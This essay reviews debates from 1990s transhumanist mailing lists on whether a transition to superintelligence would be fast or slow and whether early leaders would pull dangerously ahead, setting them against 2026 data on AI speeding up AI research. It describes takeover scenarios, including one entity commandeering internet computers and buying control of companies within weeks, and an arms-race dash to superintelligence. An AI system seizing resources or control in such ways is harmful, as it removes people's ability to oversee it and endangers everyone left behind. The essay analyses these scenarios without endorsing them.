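# Fast and slow transitions to superintelligence, and the danger of unequal early access

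## The dispute and its terms

A superintelligence is a mind, artificial or enhanced, that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Since the 1950s, mathematicians and computer scientists have speculated about how such a mind might arise and whether the transition from human-level to superhuman ability would take days or decades. Around the year 2000, subscribers to two email lists, many of whom hoped to live through the transition, argued about whether a fast one would lead to conflict. Some reasoned that it would put a small group so far ahead of everyone else that one side or the other would attack. More hopeful subscribers replied that people or machines with such abilities would bring the rest of humanity along. But helping billions of people requires factories, energy and distribution, which take time to provide regardless of anyone's intentions.

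### Good's machine and Vinge's singularity

The suspicion that thinking machines would not stay at the human level for long is older than the lists. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that such machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The British mathematician I. J. Good described a mechanism in 1959 and named it in 1965. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine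 within the twentieth century.

Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of a superintelligent machine, though he added that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He wrote about machines and humanity as a whole, leaving open which people would have the machine first and what the rest would think of that.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, discussed the explosion at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) argued that technology was about to create entities with greater-than-human intelligence. It called this event a singularity, a point at which "our old models must be discarded". The word has since come to mean the whole period of very rapid change that people expect once such intelligence exists. Vinge thought it could arise in several ways.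 A computer might wake up, or a large network might do so together with its users. Interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman, or biology might improve the brain directly. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge expected a fast transition because of an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection works, because every trial has to happen in the real world. Humans run trials in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations faster still would outpace humans by a similar margin, and they would use part of their ability to make better minds, at ever shorter intervals. Vinge asked what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first such mind awoke, and admitted that he had only analogies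 to offer.

He also separated two kinds of superhuman mind. Weak superhumanity is a human-equivalent mind that runs very fast, such as an upload, which is a working copy of a particular human mind run on a computer. Strong superhumanity is a difference in kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at enormous speed might live through a thousand years of a dog's life without reaching one human insight. The distinction matters when discussing a lead, because we can say how many times faster one mind is than another but have no unit for a difference like the one between a dog's mind and a person's.

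Vinge had hoped that intelligence augmentation, which raises human ability with tools, interfaces or changes to the brain, would be a safer road than AI because humans would take part in it. He became less sure, writing in 1993 that augmenting individuals "creates a rather sinister elite", because humans evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly. He thought a mind built from nothing might be gentler. In the same paragraph, he added that much of this deadliness may be unnecessary in a modern world where losers copy the winners' tricks and find a place in the winners' enterprises. Both this fear and this hope recur in the later dispute.

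### What "fast" can mean

A fast transition, which the lists usually called a hard takeoff, goes from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman capability in days to months. A slow transition, or soft takeoff, takes years or decades, and writers who use the term generally picture much of society taking part. These labels combine features that can vary separately. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counts nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature and separates some of these features.

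The obvious way to compare transitions is by how long they take. Sandberg grades their duration by what sets the pace: the speed of computers, the time it takes to develop new hardware, the tempo of human affairs, or the tempo of history.

The speed of a transition is separate from the number of groups leading it. Sandberg calls a singularity local when one entity or a small group takes off, and global when the whole economy rises together. A single state could in principle stay ahead of everyone else for thirty years, which would be slow and local. A transition could also be very fast without one laboratory getting far ahead of the rest. When Vinge ranked the possibilities in September 1998, his first was a very hard takeoff "with fine-grained distribution", meaning one that arises among great numbers of small linked computers.

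Finally, abruptness concerns how much warning people get. Vinge expected the triggering event to surprise even the researchers who caused it. But a change can look abrupt without any acceleration, as Sandberg shows with a sketch he takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who wrote constantly on both lists. In the sketch, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence grows in a straight line, Y = a + bt, from a very low start. Observers barely notice differences among minds far below their own, so for a long time nothing seems to happen. Then the line crosses the narrow band in which humans differ from one another, and the machines soon surpass everyone, even though their growth rate hasn't changed. A society could therefore be unprepared even after decades of steady progress.

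The fear of unequal access depends on a link between how long the transition takes and how many groups are at the front. If "slow" meant that most people took part, this link would hold by definition, because no slow transition could leave most people out.

### The Extropians list and SL4

The Extropians list was the main transhumanist email list of the 1990s and early 2000s. Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including ageing and death. A reporter for the Ottawa Citizen (1995) found the Extropians to be a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians. *The Extropian Creed*, a critical essay on the website of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, goes further and says the vast majority were radical libertarians who wanted to abolish all or nearly all government. It also quotes the roboticist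 Hans Moravec, who said in 1993 that what people did hardly mattered because they would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". Some people on the list took that prospect more seriously.

Max More, one of the movement's founders, later recalled in a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter that the participants included the economist Robin Hanson, the programmer Hal Finney, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Hanson shaped much of the surviving argument. He had grown tired of conversations about the singularity that changed subject before anyone had tested a claim. He explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people, including Good, to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and for two weeks in September 1998 anyone on the list could join in.

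The selected posts that Hanson put online (Finney, Hanson and colleagues 1998) already outline the social worry. Finney suggested that laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them. The result would be "social shear", in which some people push ahead as fast as they can, others hang back, and others try to hold society together. Hanson replied that economies have always had more ideas than they could use. Dan Clemmensen and Sandberg, both on Hanson's list of invitees, wrote contrasting scenarios of how the change would go.

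The second list, SL4, was smaller and stricter. Its name refers to "shock levels", Yudkowsky's scale of futuristic ideas. In an October 2000 post, Yudkowsky explained that the scale was supposed to measure which ideas a person could take in stride, but people were using it to measure which ideas fascinated them. SL4 was running by March 2000, when Greg A, the head of a software firm, replied there to a message containing a newspaper report on a scientist's warning of "something like extinction". In a February 2002 announcement, *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky noted that the list preferred advanced topics to "rehashing the basics" and signed as a research fellow of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. A note later added to Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) dates the institute's creation to July 2000. The institute stayed close to the list and sent its first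 bulletin, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), to SL4 subscribers. The two lists also shared members. The computer engineer Wei Dai, for example, posted to the Extropians from 1997 to 2003 and to SL4 from 2002 to 2008, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*.

The participants had a stake in this dispute. When Yudkowsky (1999) founded another mailing list in *LIST: Singularitarians*, he described its members as people who wanted to bring about the singularity as fast as possible. He barred discussion of ethics, with narrow exceptions, and of whether a future is desirable in principle, and referred both topics back to the Extropians. People who expected to be among the first had an interest in believing that the first would behave well, so their doubts about this are stronger evidence than their assurances.

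### The argument in three claims

Tymes (2000), in *Incomplete Singularity*, came close to putting the whole argument into one message to the Extropians list. Adrian Tymes feared that only a small fraction of humanity would be comfortable with endless change, that the most able would join that fraction, and that the rest would stagnate. History suggested to him that when such a gap in power opens, the common people act to close it, to the cost of the elite. And bringing everyone along, which the elite might want more than anything, could be among the few things that remained impossible even for them. Taken apart, the dispute comes to two claims that make up the fear and one that makes up the hope:

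1. The faster the transition, the larger the lead and the fewer who hold it.
2. A large gap in power makes aggression likelier, either by the leaders or by those left behind.
3. Leaders who wished to could quickly bring the others up.

Claim 1 depends on whether a lead is measured in months or as a ratio of capability. This distinction is central to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought. The paper argues that when AI systems help to build their successors, the gap in capability between a leader and a rival a few months behind widens, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. It starts from a standard equation, dA/dt = kAʳ, in which A is capability and r sets how strongly capability contributes to its own growth. When r = 1, growth is exponential, and a rival on the same curve three months behind trails by a constant ratio,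 which is about 1.4 if capability doubles every six months and 8 if it doubles every month.

With r above 1, the curve approaches a vertical asymptote at a finite date, and the ratio grows. If r = 2 and the lead is again three months, the leader is 1.25 times as capable as the rival when a year remains before that date, 4 times when a month remains, and about 31 times when three days remain, though the lead in time is still three months. Real growth would flatten out before the asymptote, as the paper stresses. If both sides then met the same ceiling, the rival would reach it three months late and the ratio would fall back to one, unless the leader had used the interval to prevent it.

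This assumes that the rival advances alone, without copying, buying or stealing what the leader has. The evidence relevant to claim 1 is therefore how long past first movers stayed ahead, how quickly their knowledge leaked, and whether gaps between competitors widen when a field speeds up. The claim can hold even if the leader never gains what later writers call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder take control of the world despite opposition.

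Claim 2 covers two dangers with different timing. Leaders can attack more safely the further ahead they are, whereas those left behind have reason to strike early, while striking can still work. A very fast transition might remove the second danger by leaving no time to strike. When Eugene Leitl wrote to the Extropians in August 1999 that entering the singularity meant "crossing a sea of turmoil", Yudkowsky (1999) replied that this was untrue. He said that with a worldwide computer network, some self-improving AI code and a poorly secured nanotechnology laboratory, it would all be over "before anyone has time to panic". Testing claim 2 requires cases in which one side gained a sudden lead, including those in which nobody attacked, because a list containing only wars would be selected to confirm the claim. Records of attacks that governments considered and rejected are also relevant.

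Claim 3 is that leaders who want to help everyone else will be able to. Tymes doubted it because many people would refuse the offer. The physical-constraints objection is that even if everyone accepts, somebody has to build the equipment, power it and deliver it. Suppose the leaders have enough machinery to raise a hundred people to their own level, and there are six billion to raise, roughly the world's population in 2000. The stock of machinery must then double about 26 times. This would take half a year if the stock doubled every week, or a generation if it doubled every year. Much of the disagreement over claim 3 is about that doubling time and whether a superintelligence could shorten it.

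If the objection holds, goodwill may not close the gap in time, and even a well-meaning leader could preside over the dangerous interval that claim 2 describes. It also means that slow help doesn't prove ill will. For the first few years, a generous leader short of factories and a selfish one who hoards look much alike to outsiders, and those waiting for help may assume the worse and act on it. Scarcity also affects claim 1, because a leader who needs new factories to gain material power has to wait for them too. Anyone who uses scarcity to argue against claim 3 must therefore explain why it doesn't hold the leader back equally. The usual answer is that lifting a hundred people takes far fewer resources than lifting six billion.

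Cases in which the holders of something valuable plainly wanted others to have it would help to settle claim 3, if the delay in each case were broken down by cause. Time lost to a shortage of production lines supports the objection, but a different explanation is needed for time in which finished goods sat in a warehouse, or in which the owner of something that costs almost nothing to copy chose not to share it.

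## A sudden jump or a broad rise: exchanges of 1998 to 2002

In May 1998, four months before Hanson's discussion of Vinge, two subscribers to the Extropians list tried to explain why a fast transition might also involve only a few people. They agreed on where their views differed, which is rare in this literature. Dan Clemmensen expected one person with a computer to set off the change within weeks, while Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscience researcher, expected thousands of people to make the transition together over several years.

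### One person and a computer

Clemmensen had set out his scenario two years earlier in *Paths to the Singularity* (1996), which proposed that the first superintelligence would be a human and a computer system working together as one. The human would set goals, recognise patterns and make decisions. The computer would store and retrieve information, calculate, and turn the results into moving pictures the human could take in at a glance. Once the pair was modestly more creative at technical work than the best humans, it could rewrite its own software. Clemmensen expected it to make full use of every computer on the internet within a few hours. It would then buy control of suitable companies and order machine tools and more computers. He thought this would take a mind of human ability between a few days and three weeks, and the new entity perhaps only hours.

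Things could go badly even within a few weeks. People who felt threatened might try to shut down the networks, and because the economy would by then depend on them, the attempt could bring unrest or war without stopping the entity. Others might stop going to work while power stations and food deliveries still needed staff. The entity could make every human richer than anyone had ever been, Clemmensen wrote, "but we'll have to wait a few weeks". This scenario lasts only weeks, yet it includes both the aggression and the delayed help that the later dispute was about.

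On 3 May 1998 Clemmensen told the list that a mouse and a monitor would be enough to link a human and a computer into a superintelligence. The human would do whatever computers couldn't yet do, so the computer didn't have to reach human level. He thought the hardware of 1998 might already be good enough and that only some of the software was missing. He saw no reason to expect a second superintelligence before the first had taken over the world. Three days later he compared the situation to a supercooled liquid, which stays liquid below its freezing point until a seed crystal is added, then freezes almost at once. The computing power on the internet was the liquid and the unwritten software was the crystal. The comparison works only if software is the only thing missing.

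### Sandberg's reply

In his reply of 8 May, Sandberg said he was very sceptical of any claim that a single breakthrough would leave everyone but its inventor "in the dust". A system that helps people design software might improve itself quickly until the user interface became the bottleneck. Further progress would then depend on interface research, which would have its own bottlenecks. He pointed out that no single human can build a car from scratch, because the work ranges from mining and refining to aerodynamics and semiconductor design. Industry can build one because thousands of people each know part of the process. A superintelligence might need neuroscience, economics, hardware design and nanotechnology. Each field might need a whole community to try rival solutions, because a single hired expert might pick the wrong one. New hardware also takes time to build, and researchers sleep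 a third of the time. He guessed that the process would take a few years.

The next day Clemmensen summarised both positions under the names "spike" and "swell", and Sandberg accepted the summary.

| | Spike (Clemmensen) | Swell (Sandberg) |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the change | One human, or at most a few | A large part of the research community, perhaps all of society |
| How long it takes | Days or weeks | Perhaps a decade |
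| Superintelligences afterwards | One, possibly with humans as parts of it | Probably many |

The Australian writer Damien Broderick, whose book *The Spike* had supplied one of the names, protested in *Spike or Swell* (Broderick, 1998) that he had meant the word as a catchy synonym for Vinge's singularity, a horizon beyond which nobody can usefully speculate. He did not expect the rupture to happen overnight or even within a year. Sandberg answered that horizons were irrelevant to this discussion and only speed and bootstrapping mattered. Clemmensen offered to go back to "phase change", but people on the list were still contrasting spikes with swells three years later.

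### Why speed and numbers go together

Clemmensen traced the disagreement to what intelligence augmentation can do. In the spike, each technique makes its user intelligent enough to find the next one. In the swell, each technique helps only a little, or only in some fields. For example, a better interface doesn't turn interface designers into network engineers, so the designers publish it and the network engineers use it in their own work. According to Sandberg, the spike requires augmentation to raise general intelligence and the user to pick up new skills quickly, whereas the swell follows if augmentation mainly amplifies specific skills that people already have.

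How much research accelerates depends on how much each new technique speeds up the search for the next, and on how much of research it applies to. Suppose the first technique takes a year to find, all techniques are equally hard to find, and each one doubles the speed at which its user finds the next. The second takes six months, the third takes three, and the whole infinite series takes two years. If each technique adds only 10% to the user's speed, the series takes eleven years. Suppose instead that research consists of ten equal parts, each in a different field, and that a technique makes one part instantaneous. The other nine take as long as before, so research as a whole speeds up by about 11%. Even if nine parts become instantaneous, the tenth limits research to ten times its original speed.

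The number of people in the lead also depends on whether augmentation is general or works field by field. If it is general, the first user can solve the next problem alone and needn't tell anyone, so every round adds to the lead. If it works field by field, the discoverers have to share their technique with people who have skills they lack. Each handover takes time and brings more people to the front. Sandberg asked how easily anyone could learn nanotechnology just to get around a hardware problem, and suggested that it might be quicker to give the tools to trained nanotechnologists. But he noted that an augmentation might become so personal over the years that its owner couldn't simply give it away, and new users would have to grow into it. That would slow the broad rise and give early users an advantage that latecomers couldn't buy.

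This gives a reason to think that faster transitions have fewer leaders, so the claim no longer has to be true by definition. But speed and the number of leaders are less closely linked than the two scenarios suggest. A rich company or a government could employ all the necessary specialists and keep their results to itself, and the transition would then take years and still leave one group ahead. Clemmensen had conceded on 6 May that his argument against larger groups was weaker than he had thought, and that a workgroup in a laboratory might start the change.

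Sandberg's crowd is also smaller than it sounds. He wrote of "definitely more than a few thousand" people, and in 1998 six thousand people were about one in a million of the world's population. He admitted that, from a distance, it might look as though a small fraction of humanity had transcended almost immediately. He expected the divide to fall between those who took up the available tools in time and those who didn't, with no board reviewing applications. The swell rules out a lone leader, but not a large gap between participants and everyone else.

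### Printing, computers and an event that can happen only once

Clemmensen granted that the historical evidence supported a swell. Movable type, the computer and the graphical interface had all augmented human intelligence, and none had caused a spike. Believers in the spike replied that history can't be a guide, because a spike can happen only once. Sandberg agreed that their case depended on the idea that no earlier technique had been powerful enough.

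The reply is right that anyone who discusses the spike before it happens will find no spike in the past, whether or not one is coming. This answers an objection but gives no reason to expect a spike, since the same reply could defend a prediction of any unprecedented event. Three cases without a spike are also weak evidence against one. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of something that has not happened so far, gives the next technique a one-in-five chance of causing a spike after three that did not. If we count writing, logarithms, the telegraph and so on until we have thirty, the chance falls to one in 32. The estimate depends on which inventions count as the same kind, and the two sides disagreed about that.

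The historical cases are more useful for checking the mechanism. About five hundred years passed between Gutenberg's press and the first electronic computers, and about thirty more before the first graphical interfaces. A spike would need such shrinking intervals. However, population, wealth and schooling also grew over those centuries, and the computer came from the work of mathematicians, electrical engineers and many others, not from a printer working alone. This fits Sandberg's account better.

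Hanson pressed the point about precedents that September, telling Yudkowsky that it would be "a very weak argument" to say that superintelligence is unlike anything known and that one's own growth estimates are therefore as good as any other. Later that month he asked Yudkowsky to choose which past growth processes were relevant, and suggested the evolution of the biosphere, the world economy, animal learning, cities and scientific progress, among others. Yudkowsky answered the first challenge by saying that he had designed a self-improving AI and was describing how he thought it would work. That is at least an argument about a mechanism, but nobody had built the design. Yudkowsky also objected to the suggestion that he was fighting alone, and named Moravec and the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler as allies. Hanson and Yudkowsky later continued the argument in a book written with colleagues.

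Those who expected a sudden change disagreed about what would cause it. Yudkowsky considered human enhancement slow because it takes two steps, in which technology improves a mind and the mind then improves the technology, while an AI that rewrites itself needs only one. The surgical methods he had in mind would also take years of lead time and would have to begin in infancy to be really effective. Clemmensen thought pure AI had almost no chance of being the starting point, because it would be harder to build than a human-computer partnership. If both objections were right, neither route would produce a sudden change.

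In January 2002 Clemmensen recalled that in 1996 he had predicted a singularity within ten years, and he called the figure arbitrary. No singularity had occurred by the end of 2006, even though computers and programming tools improved throughout that decade. This counts somewhat against his idea that the world of 1998 lacked only a piece of software.

### The dispute in 2001

Max More was sceptical of the jump from the start. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Human AI to superhuman*, quotes him as saying that, among people who hear Vinge's idea, far more doubt that human-level AI can be achieved than doubt the immediate jump from there to superhuman intelligence. More himself doubted the immediate jump, but not that human-level AI would come at some point. By February 2001 he was president of the Extropy Institute, the movement's main organisation. More (2001), in *The non-existence of posthumans*, told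 the Extropians list that he was "something of a Singularity skeptic" who expected a powerful swell.

Broderick (2001), in *That swell spike*, replied the same day that this was a matter of perspective, since what people experience as a swell is a dramatic spike on a graph covering thousands of years. He hoped that people living through the change would experience it as a wave they could surf, but he remained agnostic because he didn't know what time lags "the balkiness of the world" would impose on each upgrade. Broderick is right about the graph, but the danger of unequal access depends on how long the change takes compared with the time people need to respond. Ten years is enough time to retrain, pass laws or copy a rival's methods, while people can do very little in a weekend.

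The science-fiction writer Charlie Stross argued that the curve might flatten. He wrote that individual technologies follow an S-shaped path, with a slow start, a steep middle and a plateau. Their combined progress can look exponential as long as new technologies keep appearing, and an AI of human ability running on faster hardware would develop them very quickly. Stross treated higher orders of intelligence as a separate matter and called them a "big leap of faith" because there was no evidence for them. If they are impossible, he added in a second message, progress may be very rapid for a period and then reach a plateau not so different from what people understand today. A plateau could let rivals catch up, as in Forethought's model.

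In the second message Stross also proposed a physical limit on the speed of change. No signal travels faster than light, so minds scattered over light-minutes or light-hours would change several orders of magnitude more slowly than minds on a single planet. This is correct, but the delay would slow the spread of the change through the solar system and do little to slow the leading group at the centre. Light takes only about 0.07 seconds to travel halfway around the Earth and far less to cross a building.

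### More's surge

A year later, More worked out his alternative in a published dialogue with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002) starts from three meanings of "singularity". It can mean a point beyond which prediction fails, or a runaway of AIs that leave humans behind or, in happier versions, lift them up by uploading them. More preferred a third meaning, a "surge", in which change accelerates and transforms the human condition quickly but without a break. People could be at different stages at the same time, and each person could pass through the stages gradually. He thought very long lives would probably come before superintelligence.

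Kurzweil also described a surge, but he showed that a small change in assumptions would make growth infinite in a finite time. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V the computing power available. Leaving out constants, knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, so dW/dt = V. If computing power is proportional to knowledge, then V = W, and both grow exponentially but never become infinite. Moravec had objected to him in 1999 that independent innovations multiply each other. An algorithm that halves the work, a chip design that doubles the output of each gate and a process that doubles the number of gates together give an eightfold gain. This suggests V = eᵂ, in which case both knowledge and computing power become infinite at a finite date.

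The two settled on a position in between. Kurzweil noted that if spending on computers also rises in proportion to knowledge, total computing power grows as W², which also becomes infinite at a finite date. These are the cases r = 1 and r = 2 of Forethought's equation. If W starts at 1 and the constant is 1, the curve reaches infinity after one unit of time when r = 2 and after ten units when r = 1.1. Moravec's curve might also look like an ordinary exponential for part of its length, so a steady trend doesn't rule out a later spike.

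Max More found the trends persuasive but doubted that they covered everything. He thought the equations might describe how fast people invent things but overstate how fast they put them to use. Businesses had used computers for decades before the effect on productivity became evident in the mid-1990s. In his consulting work, he saw firms fail with good software because they hadn't changed their procedures or their employees' incentives. He expected the slower parts of technology and society to hold back the faster ones. Kurzweil disagreed, pointing out that some people still plough with oxen and this doesn't slow Intel down.

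Both can be right, because the examples concern different people. Intel doesn't need a farmer with an ox, but a firm that installs new software depends on the employees who have to use it. Slow parts of society therefore restrain the leaders only where the leaders rely on them. Elsewhere, the leaders keep advancing and the gap widens, even in a transition that lasts decades. More's surge is gentler than Clemmensen's spike, but it doesn't inherently protect people the leaders don't need.

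They differed less about dates. More's best guess was around the middle of the century and Kurzweil's was 2045.

### Measured progress in 2025 and 2026

Researchers can now compare these scenarios with data. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, or standard tests of AI models, into a single scale. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Two months later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174. This was above the trend projected from reasoning models before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Comparing scores from different editions of the index requires some care because Epoch AI has changed its statistical method, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian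 model*. Still, a rise that researchers can follow over two years is much closer to Sandberg's timescale than to Clemmensen's.

AI progress may be speeding up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated how much Anthropic's own systems accelerate its research. Zvi Mowshowitz reports METR's main estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Capabilities are estimated to be advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the increase, with some uncertainty, to AI doing AI research. Mowshowitz concedes that the publicly available models alone could be read as showing a single jump, with progress otherwise at the old pace. The acceleration becomes clear when the data include models Anthropic had not released.

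A doubled pace would shorten Sandberg's decade to five years. Shortening it to Clemmensen's weeks would require each doubling to bring on the next one sooner, and this estimate covers only one doubling. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't check the point on which Clemmensen and Sandberg disagreed.

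OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives more detail about the company's own work. Its figures cover agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By type of work, agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, 35% of those that involved launching it, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI calls the gains "jagged" and says that humans remain a core part of the research.

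These results partly support both sides of the 1998 argument. Agents of the same general kind now work across many tasks, which is closer to Clemmensen's general augmentation than anything available in 1998. But they are much better at some tasks than at others, so the work left to humans can still limit the speed of progress, as in Sandberg's shifting bottlenecks. OpenAI's breakdown covers only AI research and doesn't test whether the same agents could take over the work in chip manufacturing or neuroscience.

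The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks that the popular charts exaggerate even this much. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google on how long a task AI can complete. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, while real research is messier. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. His evidence is a good reason not to predict the date of superintelligence from a benchmark chart, but it is weaker evidence against acceleration, since success on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks almost tripled in seven months. At METR itself, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also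 getting harder to measure.

Neither scenario included a handful of leading companies that each employ many specialists and keep some of their best models to themselves. These companies also sell capable models to the public, so the tools spread, but not all at once. Even inside OpenAI, people use them very unequally. In October 2026 the median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Based on the growth rates OpenAI gives, the ratio between the two had risen from about 7.6 to 9.6 in a month. Spending is only a rough guide to what someone gets done, but these colleagues have access to much the same tools.

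## People left behind: list debates of 1998 and 2000

Even Sandberg's broad rise left out everyone who didn't take up the new tools in time. In September 1998, participants in the discussion of Vinge's singularity brought up what those people might do about it. Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer who was one of the 34 people Hanson had invited, said his only comment was that most of humanity would not take part.

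### Outraged humanity and social shear

Benford argued from physics. If the solution of an equation runs off to infinity, "a simple resistive term" will stop it, and he thought the real world always has one because nothing works perfectly. There are always glitches and failures of power or support. A small group that pulled ahead despite these problems would still need the necessities of life, and would have to defend itself against envy, which he called eternal, and the "slings and arrows of outraged humanity".

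Resistance can stop capability from running away only if it grows fast enough. Without resistance, the r = 2 case of Forethought's equation, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after one unit of time. If we subtract a resistance equal to half of A, capability still reaches infinity, after about 1.4 units. If we instead subtract a hundredth of A³, capability levels off at 100. Glitches and power cuts seem closer to the weaker kind of resistance, since a more capable group should find them easier to deal with. Deliberate opposition could be the stronger kind if people fight harder as the gap grows.

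Benford was unclear about whether the people left behind would fight. Shortly after mentioning the outrage, he wrote that most of humanity would barely be aware of a group that had gone beyond view. Both could be true at different times, since people could be outraged while the group still depended on their food and electricity, and indifferent once it had gone. But his only support for the outrage was the remark about envy, and he mentioned no riot, revolution or confiscation.

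Vinge's reply was friendly. He agreed that nothing would literally become infinite, and suggested that some barriers that seem immovable might be misconceptions. He objected only to Benford's last point, that anyone who wanted physical power would have to deal with the rest of us. Vinge thought it plausible that the new beings would quickly build what they needed for themselves and rely little on "the stay-behinds".

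Neither man estimated how soon the few could supply themselves, though a great deal depends on it. While the few need other people's power stations, the many can bargain by refusing to supply them, or try to shut everything down, as Clemmensen had feared. Both options are gone once the few are independent. If that takes thirty years, there is time to negotiate a share of the benefits, but if it takes a month, anyone who distrusts the few has only that month to act.

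Yudkowsky thought the whole idea reflected professional prejudice. Finney and colleagues include his parody of the debate in the style of the King James Bible, in which science-fiction authors announce that the singularity "shall be entered by but a few". Others would impede these few, and the superintelligent would fail for lack of infrastructure. In his telling, the science-fiction authors believed this because they had watched the government mishandle the space programme. He mocked mathematicians, economists and himself in the same way. He may well have been right about where everyone's opinions came from, but that would not show that the opinions were wrong.

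Finney (1998) had described the same danger without mentioning envy. His post on "social shear" ended by warning that shear strain "often resolves itself catastrophically". In geology, shear strain builds up when two bodies of rock push past each other while friction holds them together. The rock bends for years, then slips suddenly in an earthquake. The comparison implies that the danger is greatest while the two groups still share courts, schools and employers, because the people who are far behind feel the difference every day. A group that has left society entirely puts no strain on it.

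Finney's "often" describes rocks, and he gave no example of a society that broke in this way. Hanson's answer, that people have always had more ideas than they could use, suggests that societies can live with some shear for a long time, but he named no country or period either. His answer also covers only differences of the size that past economies faced. He estimated that if growth came to follow total computing power, the doubling time might be two years, and he doubted that this was fast enough to count as Vinge's scenario. At that rate, someone who stood still for ten years would fall behind by a factor of 32.

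### Vinge on neighbours, rivals and losers

In his comment on Vinge, Sandberg asked whether faster growth would drive groups apart. Vinge replied that he expected geography to matter less. Something like a third world might be spread through the whole world, "perhaps even city block by city block", and he expected this to cause acute social strain. He also thought latecomers would lose an old advantage. In the past, advanced regions had been reluctant to scrap expensive equipment, so regions that started later could install something better. Vinge expected new technology to be so superior and easy to install that everyone would replace the old, however much they had spent on it.

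Vinge thought one of the few really deadly possibilities was a hard takeoff during an arms race. Two states would each believe that the first to build a superintelligence would win for good. They would spy on each other with ever better technology, and the race would come down to a few final hours in which both took very large risks. Vinge thought this could cause human extinction. The danger here comes from two nearly level rivals, each afraid that the other will get far ahead, so preventing a large lead would not be enough to make a policy safe. Vinge still thought a slow transition would be "ever so much safer" and hoped for one, though he expected a fast one.

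Vinge attached a more hopeful essay, written in 1996, about competition that does not destroy the losers. Very different types of bacteria exchange genes, so a solution that fails today can still be used later. When a company fails, its people and knowledge often go on to other companies. Vinge suggested that minds that could merge and divide might compete in the same way, with the losers still taking part.

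Unlike Benford and Finney, Vinge gave examples, but neither is very reassuring for the people left behind. A company hires a failed rival's engineers because they know something useful, and a person who knows nothing a superintelligence wants can't expect the same offer. Bacterial genes may survive for billions of years, but individual bacteria die in enormous numbers.

In another post in the selection, Michael Lorrey wrote that people who fell software generations behind should not feel bad, because there would always be "niches and reservations and uses for individuals of all levels". Reservations have a precedent in North America, where governments set them up for indigenous peoples while taking most of their land.

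### The thread of October 2000

Tymes's fear of a singularity that only a few could enter grew out of a family disagreement. Someone on the Extropians list had urged him to push his relatives to sign up for cryonics, which means freezing people at death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. He wanted it for himself, but his relatives refused, and he thought nagging them would only damage the relationship. On 10 October 2000 he told the list he had been wondering why people we love won't spare us the pain of losing them.

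Tymes answered that wanting to live forever, or expecting to die, is part of who a person is. People on the list could easily imagine enjoying their billionth year, while many others pictured themselves at seventy or eighty, tired of life and having done everything they wanted to do. He saw no gradual path between these outlooks, so he thought pressing someone to switch meant asking them to reject their sense of self.

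He then applied this to change in general. People could adopt the Industrial Revolution's changes gradually because there were a finite number of them, but the singularity would bring endless change. Anyone who didn't accept this would stop at some level and watch the others "go beyond comprehension". He thought some of those ahead would exploit the rest like beasts, while others would try to help people who refused help, and neither group would do much good. He wondered whether the advanced should regard everyone else as bits of the eggshell they had hatched from. This seemed to him intellectually the safest course, but he believed, from "instinct and a reading of history", that the common people act against an elite so far above them.

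Tymes didn't say which history he had read. The only historical episode in his message is the Industrial Revolution, which he used to show how different the singularity would be. This weakens his argument, because if no earlier advance was comparable, no elite has ever stood as far above everyone else as the one he feared, and the past can't show how people would respond to such an elite. He also called those who stay behind "relative luddites". The original Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, did turn on the owners of the machines. Troops and courts defeated them, so most of the "negative consequences" fell on them rather than the elite.

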